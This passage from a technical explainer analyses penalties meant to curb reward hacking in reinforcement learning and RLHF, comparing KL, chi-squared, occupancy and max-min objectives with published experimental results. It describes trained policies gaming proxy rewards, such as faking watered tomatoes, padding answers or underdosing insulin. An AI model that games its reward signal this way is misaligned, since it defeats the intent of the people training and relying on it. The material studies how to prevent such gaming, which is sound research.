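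The disadvantage is the exponential factor. The terms in front of $C_0$ multiply to about 120 at $\beta=1$, but to about $8\times10^{10}$ at $\beta=0.1$ and $8\times10^{19}$ at $\beta=0.05$. No dataset is that large, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee at small $\beta$, although the plain estimate may need far fewer comparisons in practice. Wu and colleagues ran simulations only at $\beta=1$, with six actions and online data collection. The plain estimate did slightly worse than optimistic methods, which raise uncertain scores to encourage exploration. They didn't test it against pessimistic methods.

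The two results also bound different quantities. Zhu and colleagues bound the loss in true reward, while Wu and colleagues bound the loss in an objective equal to the true reward minus the KL penalty. At a large $\beta$, the best policy under that objective is close to the reference, so an error in the reward can do little damage and pessimism helps little. At a small $\beta$, the policy can move much further towards overrated responses, and the theorem no longer justifies leaving out the uncertainty penalty.

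## What each penalty assumes about the true reward

Occupancy and uncertainty penalties have the same mathematical form. Each replaces the proxy return with the lowest return the policy could have under any reward function in a set $\mathcal R$ of candidates for the true reward:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{R\in\mathcal R}\;J(\pi,R).$$

If the true reward belongs to the set, the policy's true return is at least its minimum return over the set. The penalty is the gap between the proxy return and this minimum. A larger set is more likely to contain the true reward, but it lowers the guaranteed return of good policies, so training misses more improvements. The proposals differ in how they choose the set.

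### The set behind the KL penalty

The action-level KL penalty has this form too. For a single prompt with proxy reward $\tilde R$, let the set contain every reward $R$ that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{(\tilde R-R)/\beta}\big]\le 1.$$

With $t=1/\beta$ and $X=\tilde R-R$, the inequality behind the KL penalty's guarantee for light-tailed errors then gives $\mathbb{E}_\pi[R]\ge\mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde R]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Equality holds for the reward $\tilde R-\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which is in the set, so the KL-regularised objective is exactly the worst-case expected reward over this set. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* cites earlier proofs of a similar equivalence for entropy-regularised reinforcement learning.

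The condition requires large overestimates to be exponentially rare. At $\beta=0.05$, the proxy can overrate at most one in 485 million samples from the reference policy by a point or more. Lowering $\beta$ makes the condition stricter, so a developer who weakens the KL penalty is assuming a more accurate reward model.

### The worst reward with a given correlation

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* makes the same assumption as Laidlaw and colleagues' Theorem 5.1, that the proxy and the true reward have correlation $r$ on the reference policy's behaviour. Its set of possible true rewards contains every reward function with that correlation and a given mean and standard deviation under the reference policy. The mean and standard deviation shift and rescale the worst-case return without changing which policy is best, so we can set them to 0 and 1. Let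 $\tilde Z$ be the proxy, also standardised under the reference policy.

The return averages the reward over the trained policy's occupancy, while the correlation is an average over the reference policy's. A change of measure puts both on the same footing. With $L=\mu_\pi/\mu_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[R]=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}}[L\,R],\qquad \mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}}[L]=1,\qquad \mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}}[(L-1)^2]=\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}).$$

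The paper finds the worst reward with Lagrange multipliers. We can reach the same answer in fewer steps by splitting the change in occupancy and the reward into a part proportional to the proxy and a remainder:

$$L-1=g\,\tilde Z+h,\qquad R=r\,\tilde Z+\sqrt{1-r^2}\;W.$$

Here $g=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[\tilde Z]$ is the policy's gain in proxy reward, in standard deviations. The remainder $h$ is uncorrelated with the proxy under the reference and has mean square $\chi^2-g^2$. The adversary can choose any $W$ that has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with the proxy. The cross terms vanish, leaving

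$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[R]=r\,g+\sqrt{1-r^2}\;\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}}[h\,W].$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the last expectation is at least $-\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}$, and it reaches that value when $W$ is a negative multiple of $h$. The adversary's reward is therefore

$$R^*=r\,\tilde Z-\sqrt{1-r^2}\;\frac{L-1-g\,\tilde Z}{\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}},$$

and the true reward satisfies

$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}},R)}{\sigma_R}\;\ge\;r\,g-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}})-g^2}.$$

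The adversary lowers the reward wherever the policy has increased its visits by more than the proxy score accounts for. As with Theorem 5.1, there is no guarantee for a policy that enters states the reference policy never enters.

Theorem 5.1 has $\chi^2$ where this bound has $\chi^2-g^2$. The subtraction matters most when the policy changes its occupancy in exact proportion to the proxy score. Then $\chi^2=g^2$, the penalty is zero, and the true reward rises by $r$ times the proxy gain, no matter which reward in the set is the true one. At $r=0.9$, this bound guarantees 0.9 of the proxy gain, compared with 0.63 from Theorem 5.1.

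No argument from the correlation alone can give a higher bound, because some reward in the set attains it. Yet the two bounds are positive for exactly the same policies. Squaring the condition $rg>\sqrt{1-r^2}\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}$ and rearranging gives $g>\sqrt{1-r^2}\sqrt{\chi^2}$, which is the condition in Theorem 5.1. The sharper bound doesn't certify any additional policies as safe, but it can rank them differently. Suppose $r=0.9$ and there are two policies:

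| Proxy gain | Chi-squared | Theorem 5.1 | Max-min bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| 1.6 | 5 | 0.69 | 0.76 |

ORPO's objective favours the second policy and the max-min objective favours the first, whose changes follow the proxy more closely.

### The worst case in the four-state example

In the four-state environment with $r=0.5$, the policy that doubles its exit probability has $g=0.083$ and $\chi^2=0.0276$. The max-min bound is

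$$0.5\times0.083-0.866\times\sqrt{0.0276-0.0069}\approx-0.083.$$

Theorem 5.1 gives $(0.083-0.144)/0.5\approx-0.122$. The true loss is 0.083, so the max-min bound is exact. The adversary's reward shows why:

| State | Proxy | Change in occupancy ratio, $L-1$ | Part explained by the proxy | Remainder $h$ | Adversary's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.083 | −0.083 | 1 |
| B | −1 | 0 | −0.083 | 0.083 | −1 |
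| C | −1 | −0.332 | −0.083 | −0.249 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 0.332 | 0.083 | 0.249 | −1 |

The last column shows the environment's true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues' construction is the worst case that a correlation of 0.5 allows for this change of policy.

Their three-outcome example is the opposite extreme, because the true reward rises by 0.67, the largest gain under any reward in the set. The max-min bound still allows for a loss of 0.33, so the max-min objective blocks this improvement, as ORPO's does. Avoiding this mistake requires a smaller set, which means knowing more about the true reward than its correlation with the proxy.

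The linear version of *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* can shrink the set of possible true rewards by allowing only nonnegative weighted sums of features the developer has listed. The weights the adversary chooses also show which features a policy neglects. But in the traffic simulator, the proxy uses speed where the true reward uses commute time, so a developer who listed only the proxy's features would exclude the true reward from the set.

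### Pessimism from the divergence alone

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) derives a chi-squared penalty whose coefficient can shrink as the amount of data grows, as AdvPO's can. The penalty compares the policies' action distributions, treating each response as a single action.

Suppose both responses in every comparison come from the reference policy, and the model class can represent the true reward. The fitted reward then predicts differences in true reward between such responses with a mean squared error $\varepsilon^2$ that falls in proportion to $1/n$ for $n$ comparisons. The set of candidates contains the rewards within that error. If one response comes from a new policy $\pi$ and the other from the reference, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average absolute error to

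$$\sqrt{\big(1+\chi^2(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

Chi-squared divergence limits how much accuracy the reward model can lose as the policy changes, and a developer can calculate it without an ensemble.

Chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO) modifies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. DPO relies on the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Solving that formula for the reward gives $\beta\log z$ plus a constant for each prompt, where $z=\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$. The constant cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt, so DPO uses $\beta\log z$ as the score in the Bradley–Terry model and adjusts the policy to fit the labellers' choices.

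χPO adds half the chi-squared divergence to the KL divergence in the penalty. The reward that corresponds to a policy becomes

$$r(x,y)=\beta\,(z+\log z)+\text{constant},$$

and replacing $\log z$ with $z+\log z$ is a one-line change to DPO's code. (Huang and colleagues also clip large differences.) The KL term is there for a technical reason. Under a chi-squared penalty alone, the best policy may give some responses a probability of exactly zero, and the formula for the reward then fails. The guarantee is the same however small a weight the KL term has.

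The extra $z$ sharply limits how far the policy can move. If rewards are between 0 and 1 and $\beta=0.05$, the best policy under the mixed penalty makes no response more than 21 times as likely as the reference does. Under the KL penalty the limit is $e^{20}$, or about 485 million.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four responses and two candidate rewards:

| Response | Probability under the reference | Candidate 1 (true) | Candidate 2 |
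|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1/2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | $1/(2n)$ | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | $1/(2n)$ | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | the rest | 0 | 0 |

With $n=1{,}000$ comparisons, there is a 14% chance that none of them includes response 1 or response 2. The data then fit both candidates equally well, and training may select the wrong one. If it does, the best policy under a KL penalty with $\beta=0.05$ produces response 2 about 96% of the time and gets a true reward of 0.02. Under the mixed penalty with the same $\beta$, the policy produces response 2 only 0.5% of the time and gets 0.497, almost as much as always giving response 0. Increasing $\beta$ to about 0.145 raises the KL policy's true reward to 0.47, but a still larger $\beta$ keeps the policy too close to the reference. Huang and colleagues use a more complex version of this example to show that no choice of $\beta$ gives DPO a comparable guarantee.

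For χPO they prove that, with a suitable $\beta$, the loss relative to any policy $\pi^*$ is at most of order

$$V e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{\big(1+\chi^2(\pi^*\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability $1-\delta$. Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the class, and $V$ limits the reward differences that those policies imply. As in Zhu and colleagues' result for pessimistic reward estimates, only the policy we want to match needs good coverage. Choosing the best $\beta$ requires knowing that coverage, although setting $\beta$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ works for every $\pi^*$ with a somewhat weaker bound. The factor $e^{2R_{\max}}$ is about 22,000 when rewards range up to 5, so the bound may be far too loose to say how many comparisons a real model needs.

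Like Zhu and colleagues' guarantee, this one fails if the model class can't represent the true reward or if the labellers share a bias.

### An adversarial reward that becomes a fine-tuning loss

Another way to choose the set is to admit any reward function but charge the adversary for contradicting the labellers. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, start from

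$$\max_\pi\min_R\Big\{\eta\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[R]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}[R]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)+\mathcal L(R)\Big\},$$

where $\mathcal L(R)$ is the usual loss for fitting a reward model to the comparisons. The adversary can lower the reward of an untested response at little cost, but lowering the reward of one that labellers repeatedly preferred makes $\mathcal L$ rise. The coefficient $\eta$ sets how much misfit the adversary will accept for a given reduction in the policy's reward. The baseline policy $\pi_{\mathrm{base}}$ provides a zero point for the rewards.

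This objective is hard to optimise directly, but three steps reduce it to a simple loss:

1. Exchange the maximum and the minimum, so that the adversary chooses $R$ first and the policy responds.
2. Replace the policy with its best response, the tilted distribution $\pi_R\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{R/\beta}$. The terms that depend on the policy then equal $\beta\log Z_R$, where $Z_R$ is the normalising constant.
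3. Substitute $R=\beta\log(\pi_R/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\beta\log Z_R$. The $\log Z_R$ terms cancel, and the reference policy's contribution doesn't depend on $R$.

What remains is

$$\min_\pi\Big\{\eta\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}\big[-\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]+\mathcal L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi)\Big\}.$$

The first term is the supervised fine-tuning loss on responses from the baseline policy. In their experiments, Liu and colleagues used the responses that labellers preferred. When the adversary lowers the trained policy's reward relative to the baseline, it raises the baseline's relative reward. In DPO, the policy produces a response more often when its implied reward is higher, so the adversary pushes the policy to imitate the preferred responses.

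Suppose there are three responses, a, b and c, and the only comparison favours a over b. DPO's loss is lowest when b has zero probability, however the policy divides the rest between a and c. The policy could therefore produce c half the time, although no labeller has seen c. Adding the fine-tuning loss prevents this, because the best policy then always produces a.

Step 1 is valid if the set of rewards is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. Otherwise it can fail, as it does with Huang and colleagues' two candidates when there is no KL term and the comparisons do not distinguish the candidates. A policy that chooses first should give response 0, which is worth 0.5 under both candidates. If the adversary chooses first, the policy can pick the response worth 1 under the chosen candidate, so the order changes the value from 0.5 to 1 and the exchange is invalid.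 Adding the average of the two candidates to the set would make the exchange valid, because no response is worth more than 0.5 under that average.

Huang and colleagues argue that large language models don't meet the convexity conditions behind these guarantees. They show that without convexity, DPO with a fine-tuning loss can fail even when the data cover a good policy. The loss may still help in practice. Liu and colleagues report better results with it than with DPO alone on two 7-billion-parameter chat models, but their proof doesn't explain those gains if the convexity conditions don't hold.

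### What an ensemble leaves out

An ensemble's set contains the rewards its members have learned. Under the worst-case rule, the adversary may pick a different member for each response. None of the ensemble rules lowers a score that all members agree on.

In Huang and colleagues' example, an ensemble with one member for each candidate would give responses 1 and 2 a minimum score of 0, and the policy would correctly choose response 0. If five models all learned the second candidate, they would all score response 2 highest. Chi-squared penalises a large move towards response 2 in both cases, because its set of rewards includes some that no model has learned. It also penalises the same move towards response 1, which is the best response.

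The spread of an ensemble is useful only if it matches the size of the real errors. Hahami and colleagues point out that standard training discards information that would help, because a response that people prefer 51% of the time and one that they prefer 99% of the time can receive the same label, "preferred". They suggest recording how confident each judgement is and training the model to predict that confidence, with a loss such as the squared error between the predicted and recorded values.

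### Four cases

The table compares the penalties on a single prompt, where the scores have a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. In the near cases, training raises a response's probability from 20% to 40%. In the far cases, it raises it from one in a million to 10%. For the KL and occupancy penalties, the table shows how far the response's score must exceed the other responses' average to offset the penalty for the change, with $\beta=0.05$ for KL and $r=0.9$ for ORPO's penalty. For the ensemble, it shows the deduction under the variance rule with a weight of 0.5. "Split" means the ensemble members disagree as much as they did about response B in the earlier example, where one of four models gave a much lower score.

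| Case | Example | KL | Occupancy | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near, score right | Clearer summaries | 0.03 | 1.1 | About 0 if members agree |
| Near, score wrong | Padding that labellers tend to like | 0.03 | 1.1 | About 0 if members share the bias, 1.3 if split |
| Far, score right | A sound but unfamiliar method of solving a problem | 0.53 | 436 | About 0 if members agree, 1.3 if split |
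| Far, score wrong | Invented HTML tags | 0.53 | 436 | 1.3 if split, about 0 if all overrate it |

The KL penalty and the occupancy penalty each stay the same whether the score is right or wrong. The occupancy penalty does partly account for the proxy's quality, through the correlation $r$. If padding were common enough in the reference policy's responses to lower $r$ to 0.5, the occupancy penalty in both near cases would double to 2.2, so the penalty on clearer summaries would rise too.

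In the far cases, the KL penalty allows any response that the reward model overrates by more than about half a point, while the occupancy penalty blocks nearly everything, including the sound new method. Of the three, only an ensemble could allow the new method and block the HTML tags, but its members would have to agree about the method and disagree about the tags, and their training guarantees neither.

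In the four-state environment, doubling the exit probability is a small change when measured by action-level KL but a large one when measured by occupancy. An ensemble would penalize it only if its members' reward estimates differed for state C or state D. If every member matched the proxy's scores of −1 for C and 1 for D, the penalty would be zero.

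## Whether occupancy penalties beat action-level penalties in experiments

The four-state environment proves that an action-level penalty can fail, but its designers built it to produce that failure. Laidlaw and colleagues also trained policies with each penalty in four simulated tasks and in RLHF. In all four simulations, penalising state-action occupancy gave more true reward than either action-level penalty. The margin was wide in the glucose simulator and narrow in traffic. Two papers from 2026 questioned how accurately ORPO estimates occupancy and whether its objective can favour a good policy over one that hacks the reward.

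### The tasks and the results

| Task | What the policy controls | Proxy reward | True reward | Reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Some of the cars where an on-ramp joins a highway | Mainly the average speed of all cars | Mainly short commutes | Imitates a standard model of human driving |
| Pandemic | The level of lockdown | Few infections and light, steady restrictions | The same, plus political cost | Imitates a mix of hand-written and real government strategies |
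| Glucose | Insulin doses for a patient with type 1 diabetes | Mainly low monetary cost | A standard measure of health risk | Imitates a controller tuned by the simulator's designers |
| Gridworld | A robot that waters tomatoes | Tomatoes that appear watered | Tomatoes that are watered | Trained on the true reward, then given 10% random actions |
| RLHF | The responses of a 1.4-billion-parameter language model | Scores from a 70-million-parameter reward model | Scores from an 8-billion-parameter reward model | The SFT model |

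In every task, the policy trained on the proxy without a penalty earned less true reward than the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues tuned the training settings to ensure this. The experiments therefore test how well each penalty prevents reward hacking, but not how much improvement it would block when the proxy is good.

For each combination of penalty and coefficient, they trained five policies with different random seeds. The next table gives the median true reward at each penalty's best coefficient, with the standard deviation across seeds. Higher rewards are better. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

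| Penalty | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Gridworld | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action-level KL | −1.33 ± 0.05 | −12.20 ± 0.06 | −73.4 ± 8.3 | 6.33 ± 0.11 | 16.81 ± 0.27 |
| Action-level chi-squared | −1.29 ± 0.10 | −12.29 ± 0.05 | −74.8 ± 11.8 | 6.24 ± 0.09 | 16.94 ± 0.07 |
| State occupancy KL | −1.34 ± 22.6 | −10.24 ± 0.54 | −58.4 ± 3.4 | 7.07 ± 0.11 | – |
| State occupancy chi-squared | −2.18 ± 0.38 | −10.68 ± 0.15 | −54.7 ± 1.0 | 9.07 ± 0.06 | – |
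| State-action occupancy KL | −1.25 ± 0.06 | −11.73 ± 0.19 | −48.9 ± 0.5 | 6.86 ± 0.17 | – |
| State-action occupancy chi-squared | −1.15 ± 0.05 | −11.17 ± 0.17 | −47.6 ± 0.6 | 9.17 ± 0.11 | – |
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −57.38 ± 3.53 | −29.57 ± 6.86 | −599.0 ± 1.6 | 2.35 ± 0.14 | 9.16 ± 0.80 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 ± 0.11 | −2.65 ± 0.83 | −43.4 ± 0.8 | 8.54 ± 0.12 | – |

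State-action occupancy penalties beat both action-level penalties in every simulation, whether they used KL or chi-squared. Laidlaw and colleagues' conclusion that occupancy penalties consistently outperform action-level ones outside RLHF therefore holds for state-action occupancy, but not for state-only occupancy. In traffic, the state-only chi-squared penalty scored −2.18, barely better than the reference and well below both action-level penalties. The state-only KL penalty had a median close to those of the action-level penalties, but its standard deviation of 22.6 shows that at least one of the five runs failed badly. According to *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, both rewards in the traffic simulator include acceleration. If acceleration depends on the chosen action as well as the state, the state-only version of Theorem 5.1 doesn't apply.

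The size of the improvement also varies. In the glucose environment, the state-action chi-squared penalty closed 86% of the gap between the reference policy and a policy trained on the true reward, while the action-level penalties closed none of it. In the traffic environment, the same chi-squared penalty closed 84%, against 73% for the better action-level penalty. In the pandemic simulator, even the best occupancy penalty closed only 21%. The proxy reward there omits political cost, and staying close to the reference policy can provide only limited information about it.

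In the gridworld, the best occupancy penalties did better than training on the true reward, so the true-reward baseline isn't really an upper limit. The reference policy in this task is also more helpful than the ones developers usually have. It is a good policy with random actions added, so a trained policy could improve on it just by behaving the same way with fewer mistakes.

In the glucose simulator, penalizing occupancy instead of actions matters more than replacing KL with chi-squared, since KL on state-action occupancy already gets −48.9. In the gridworld, both changes help. The full gridworld results include better runs for the KL occupancy penalties than the main table (7.62 for states and 7.32 for state-action pairs), but these are still well below the chi-squared results.

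### Why action-level penalties failed in the glucose simulator

The glucose policy takes a patient's recent glucose levels and insulin doses as input and chooses the next dose. Its reference policy imitates a feedback controller, which calculates the dose from how far glucose is from its target, how long it has been off target and how fast it is changing. Without a penalty, the trained policy saves money but harms the patient, and the true reward falls from −72.6 to −599.

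The results for KL penalties isolate the effect of comparing occupancies instead of actions:

| KL coefficient | Action-level penalty | State-action occupancy penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | −593.6 | −497.9 |
| 0.0015 | −459.9 | −181.6 |
| 0.006 | −154.5 | −61.9 |
| 0.015 | −84.1 | −48.9 |
| 0.03 | −98.3 | −49.6 |
| 0.06 | −88.6 | −78.3 |
| 0.3 | −73.4 | −127.3 |
| 0.6 | −88.6 | −118.5 |

Laidlaw and colleagues tried 14 coefficients for the action-level KL penalty, from 0.00003 to 0.6, and none gave a median above the reference policy's −72.6. With a weak penalty, the policy gave too little insulin, while a strong one prevented most of the harm but also any improvement.

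Slight underdosing at every step barely changes the distribution of doses. The occupancy penalty measures the resulting change in glucose directly, so a moderate coefficient can rule out underdosing while allowing other changes to the doses.

The state-only chi-squared penalty did worse than the state-action version, earning −54.7 compared with −47.6, even though the state-only penalty doesn't penalise a change of dose that leaves glucose levels the same. Large changes in dosing may be a sign that the policy is exploiting the proxy, but the experiments don't test this explanation.

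In the traffic environment, by contrast, the harmful policy's actions differ sharply from the reference policy's, because a car can only hold up the on-ramp by staying stopped where human drivers would move. This probably explains why action-level penalties worked nearly as well as occupancy penalties there.

### Chi-squared against KL in RLHF

For a chatbot that answers one prompt, occupancy and action distributions coincide, so the RLHF experiment compares only chi-squared with KL. It follows a set-up that Coste and colleagues used for their ensembles. Training with the chi-squared penalty raised the gold reward from the SFT model's 16.37 to 16.94, and training with the KL penalty raised it to 16.81. Laidlaw and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini compare each trained model's responses with the SFT model's. It chose the chi-squared model's response over the SFT model's 52.8% of the time, and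 the KL model's 51.5% of the time (medians over five seeds).

The penalties differed more in reliability. Win rates ranged from 52.0% to 54.0% across the five chi-squared runs and from 11.9% to 53.8% across the KL runs, because reward hacking occurred in one KL run. The next stronger KL coefficient gave consistent results but reduced the median gold reward to 16.52. Chi-squared also exceeded the SFT model's gold reward at five of the nine coefficients, compared with two for KL.

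These results may depend on how the experimenters implemented the penalties. They added both to the training loss instead of subtracting them from the reward. With $u=\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$, the two terms were

$$\text{KL: }\log u+\frac1u-1,\qquad \text{chi-squared: }u+\frac1u-2.$$

The KL term is the estimator K3, whose gradient is biased when it is part of the loss. The chi-squared term has the same problem. The average gradients of the two terms are

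$$\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi)+\tfrac12\nabla\chi^2(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The first is the gradient of the KL divergence with its arguments swapped, which is much less sensitive to responses that are rare under the reference. Suppose training raises a response's probability from one in a million to 10%, taking the extra probability evenly from the others. The usual KL divergence is then 1.06 nats, but the swapped one is 0.11. The penalty in the KL runs therefore did unusually little to discourage the kind of response that a reward model is likely to overrate. A KL penalty subtracted from the reward might have done better.

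The gold reward model is also only a stand-in. Laidlaw and colleagues found that a policy could hack it too, given enough optimisation, so they didn't train a policy on it as an upper limit.

### Choosing the coefficient without the true reward

Every figure in the main comparison uses the coefficient that gave the most true reward, but a developer couldn't identify that coefficient. Even in a simulator, this choice inflates the results slightly, because the same five runs were used to pick the coefficient and to calculate the reported score. A fairer test would fix one rule for choosing the coefficient on all the tasks.

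Theorem 5.1 suggests using a fixed fraction of $\sigma_{\tilde R}$, the proxy reward's standard deviation. Laidlaw and colleagues tried the same seven fractions in each simulation. The table gives the median true reward at the four largest fractions, using chi-squared throughout.

| Penalty | Fraction of $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-action occupancy | 0.1 | −1.35 | −12.02 | −55.2 | 9.16 |
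| State-action occupancy | 0.2 | −1.15 | −12.18 | −47.5 | 9.17 |
| State-action occupancy | 0.5 | −1.38 | −12.34 | −50.9 | 8.61 |
| State-action occupancy | 1 | −1.85 | −12.20 | −113.3 | 7.99 |
| Action-level | 0.1 | −62.01 | −12.45 | −76.6 | 6.17 |
| Action-level | 0.2 | −50.84 | −12.31 | −84.7 | 6.16 |
| Action-level | 0.5 | −1.29 | −12.29 | −85.6 | 6.19 |
| Action-level | 1 | −1.70 | −12.39 | −74.8 | 6.14 |
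| Reference policy | – | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |

The occupancy penalty's median beat the reference policy in all four tasks at a fraction of 0.2, although the improvement in the pandemic simulator was much smaller than the variation between seeds. The action-level penalty's median didn't beat it in all four tasks at any fraction. Selecting coefficients by true reward therefore doesn't explain the advantage of state-action occupancy.

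Still, 0.2 looks like a good choice only in hindsight. Setting the coefficient too low can hurt performance. At 0.1, the median traffic run still did well, but the standard deviation was about 30, so some runs failed. At 0.05, the median fell to −54.4. The theorem also gives a fraction of 0.2 only if the correlation between the proxy and the true reward is 0.98. If the correlation is lower, the theorem requires a stronger penalty, so its guarantee doesn't cover the good results at 0.2.

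### Errors in the estimated occupancy

The poor glucose result at a fraction of 1 is hard to reconcile with the theory. At that coefficient, the best policy under the penalised objective should earn at least as much true reward as the reference policy for any positive correlation. Yet training started from the reference policy, and the true reward fell from −72.6 to −113.3. The likely causes are errors in the estimated penalty or a failure of the optimiser.

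ORPO trains its discriminator on a changing policy, so the order of updates can matter. When Laidlaw and colleagues updated the policy before the discriminator in each round, the pandemic result fell from −10.68 to −11.51 and its standard deviation rose from 0.15 to 0.40. Results on the other three tasks changed little.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* found that ORPO's discriminator also receives too few updates per round to fit its data properly. As a result, some ORPO policies spent time in state-action pairs that the reference policy never visits, where the penalty should be extremely large. When the paper retrained ORPO with the same architecture but many more discriminator updates, the new policies spent much less time in those pairs and had better worst-case returns.

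The paper found no such pairs in the pandemic and glucose simulators, but this is weak evidence that the policies avoided them. The paper identified unvisited pairs by looking for infinite discriminator outputs, so a discriminator that misses these pairs during training can also miss them during evaluation. The paper acknowledges that its discriminator may have been undertrained or unable to detect rare events.

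The paper proves a bound on the average error of the estimated occupancy ratio. The bound is a constant plus a term that shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/4}$ for $n$ samples, so halving that term takes sixteen times as many samples.

### Training against the worst correlated reward

The same paper compared its max-min method with ORPO on the same five tasks, using five seeds per method. The experiments included the linear version of max-min training and the version of ORPO with a better-trained discriminator.

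The max-min policies had the highest worst-case returns, followed by the linear version. The order of these two reversed when the adversary could use only weighted sums of listed features, as the linear version assumes. Both beat ORPO on both measures, as expected, since they were trained to maximise those measures and ORPO wasn't. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* describes its methods only as competitive on the true reward. The evidence therefore supports max-min training for a developer who wants protection against many possible true rewards, but it doesn't show that the policies are better under the true reward in these tasks.

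The worst-case returns also leave out trajectories that enter state-action pairs the reference policy did not visit. Under the theory, rewards there can be arbitrarily low, so including these trajectories would make the worst case meaningless. But leaving them out favours policies that enter such pairs often, so the paper separately reports how much time policies spend in those pairs.

A second test measured how the policies perform under many different rewards. For each correlation level, the paper sampled 1,000 sets of feature weights that met the correlation constraint, including weights on true-reward features missing from the proxy, and evaluated the trained traffic and pandemic policies on all of them. Max-min training gave the highest average return and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations. The linear version did best near $r=0.3$ in traffic and between 0.7 and 0.9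 in the pandemic simulator, and these ranges include the correlations used to train it. As the correlation fell, the differences between methods shrank and the variance grew. The better-trained discriminator also reduced ORPO's variance in both tasks.

The choice of $r$ remains a problem. The paper trained policies with several values and kept the one whose policy had the best worst-case return:

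| Task | Chosen $r$ |
|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3 |
| Pandemic | 0.7 |
| Glucose | 0.9 |
| Gridworld | 0.4 |
| RLHF | 0.4 |

Unlike the selection in ORPO's experiments, this procedure doesn't use the true reward, but each policy's worst case depends on the correlation $r$ assumed for it. For a fixed policy that raises the proxy reward, assuming a higher $r$ always raises the guaranteed return, because it excludes the most harmful rewards. A good score may therefore reflect an optimistic assumption instead of a safer policy. The paper says that there is no principled way to choose $r$ and that the worst case is hard to interpret when the correlation is unknown.

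These experiments compare ways of using occupancy, and the four simulations include no action-level penalties. In RLHF, the paper also tested a reward-model ensemble. The ensemble improved only slightly on the reference policy's true return and had a lower worst-case return than max-min training.

### Can any coefficient favour the intended policy?

A more basic objection is that a coefficient strong enough to stop reward hacking may also stop the improvement a developer wants. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested this in four small gridworlds:

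- In Box Moving, the agent should push a box upwards, but one cell gives a false bonus that leads it to push the box down.
- In Absent Supervisor, a shortcut crosses a forbidden cell, and the proxy penalises this only when a supervisor is present.
- In Tomato Watering, a bucket makes every cell look like a watered tomato.
- In Rocks and Diamonds, a switch turns the penalty for delivering rocks into a large reward.

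They trained three policies in each world. The reference policy $F$ learned in a version with no opportunity to hack. The hacking policy $H$ learned from the proxy reward, and the intended policy $O$ learned from the true reward. Let $J_F$, $J_H$ and $J_O$ be their proxy returns, and let $D_H$ and $D_O$ be the divergence of the other two policies' occupancies from the reference's. An occupancy penalty with coefficient $\lambda$ ranks the intended policy first if

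$$J_O-\lambda D_O>J_F\qquad\text{and}\qquad J_O-\lambda D_O>J_H-\lambda D_H.$$

The first inequality sets an upper limit on the coefficient, $\lambda<(J_O-J_F)/D_O$. The second is equivalent to $\lambda(D_H-D_O)>J_H-J_O$. If the hacking policy has moved further from the reference than the intended policy has, dividing by the positive number $D_H-D_O$ gives a lower limit:

$$\lambda>\frac{J_H-J_O}{D_H-D_O}.$$

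Opryshko and colleagues print this last inequality reversed. This is probably a mistake in the text, because they announce three cases but print only two, and the printed direction is correct for the missing case, where $D_H<D_O$. If their calculations also used the printed direction, they would have been too lenient whenever the hacking policy had the higher proxy return, and the correct percentages in those cases would be lower.

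When the hacking policy has the higher proxy return, the two limits leave room for a positive coefficient exactly when

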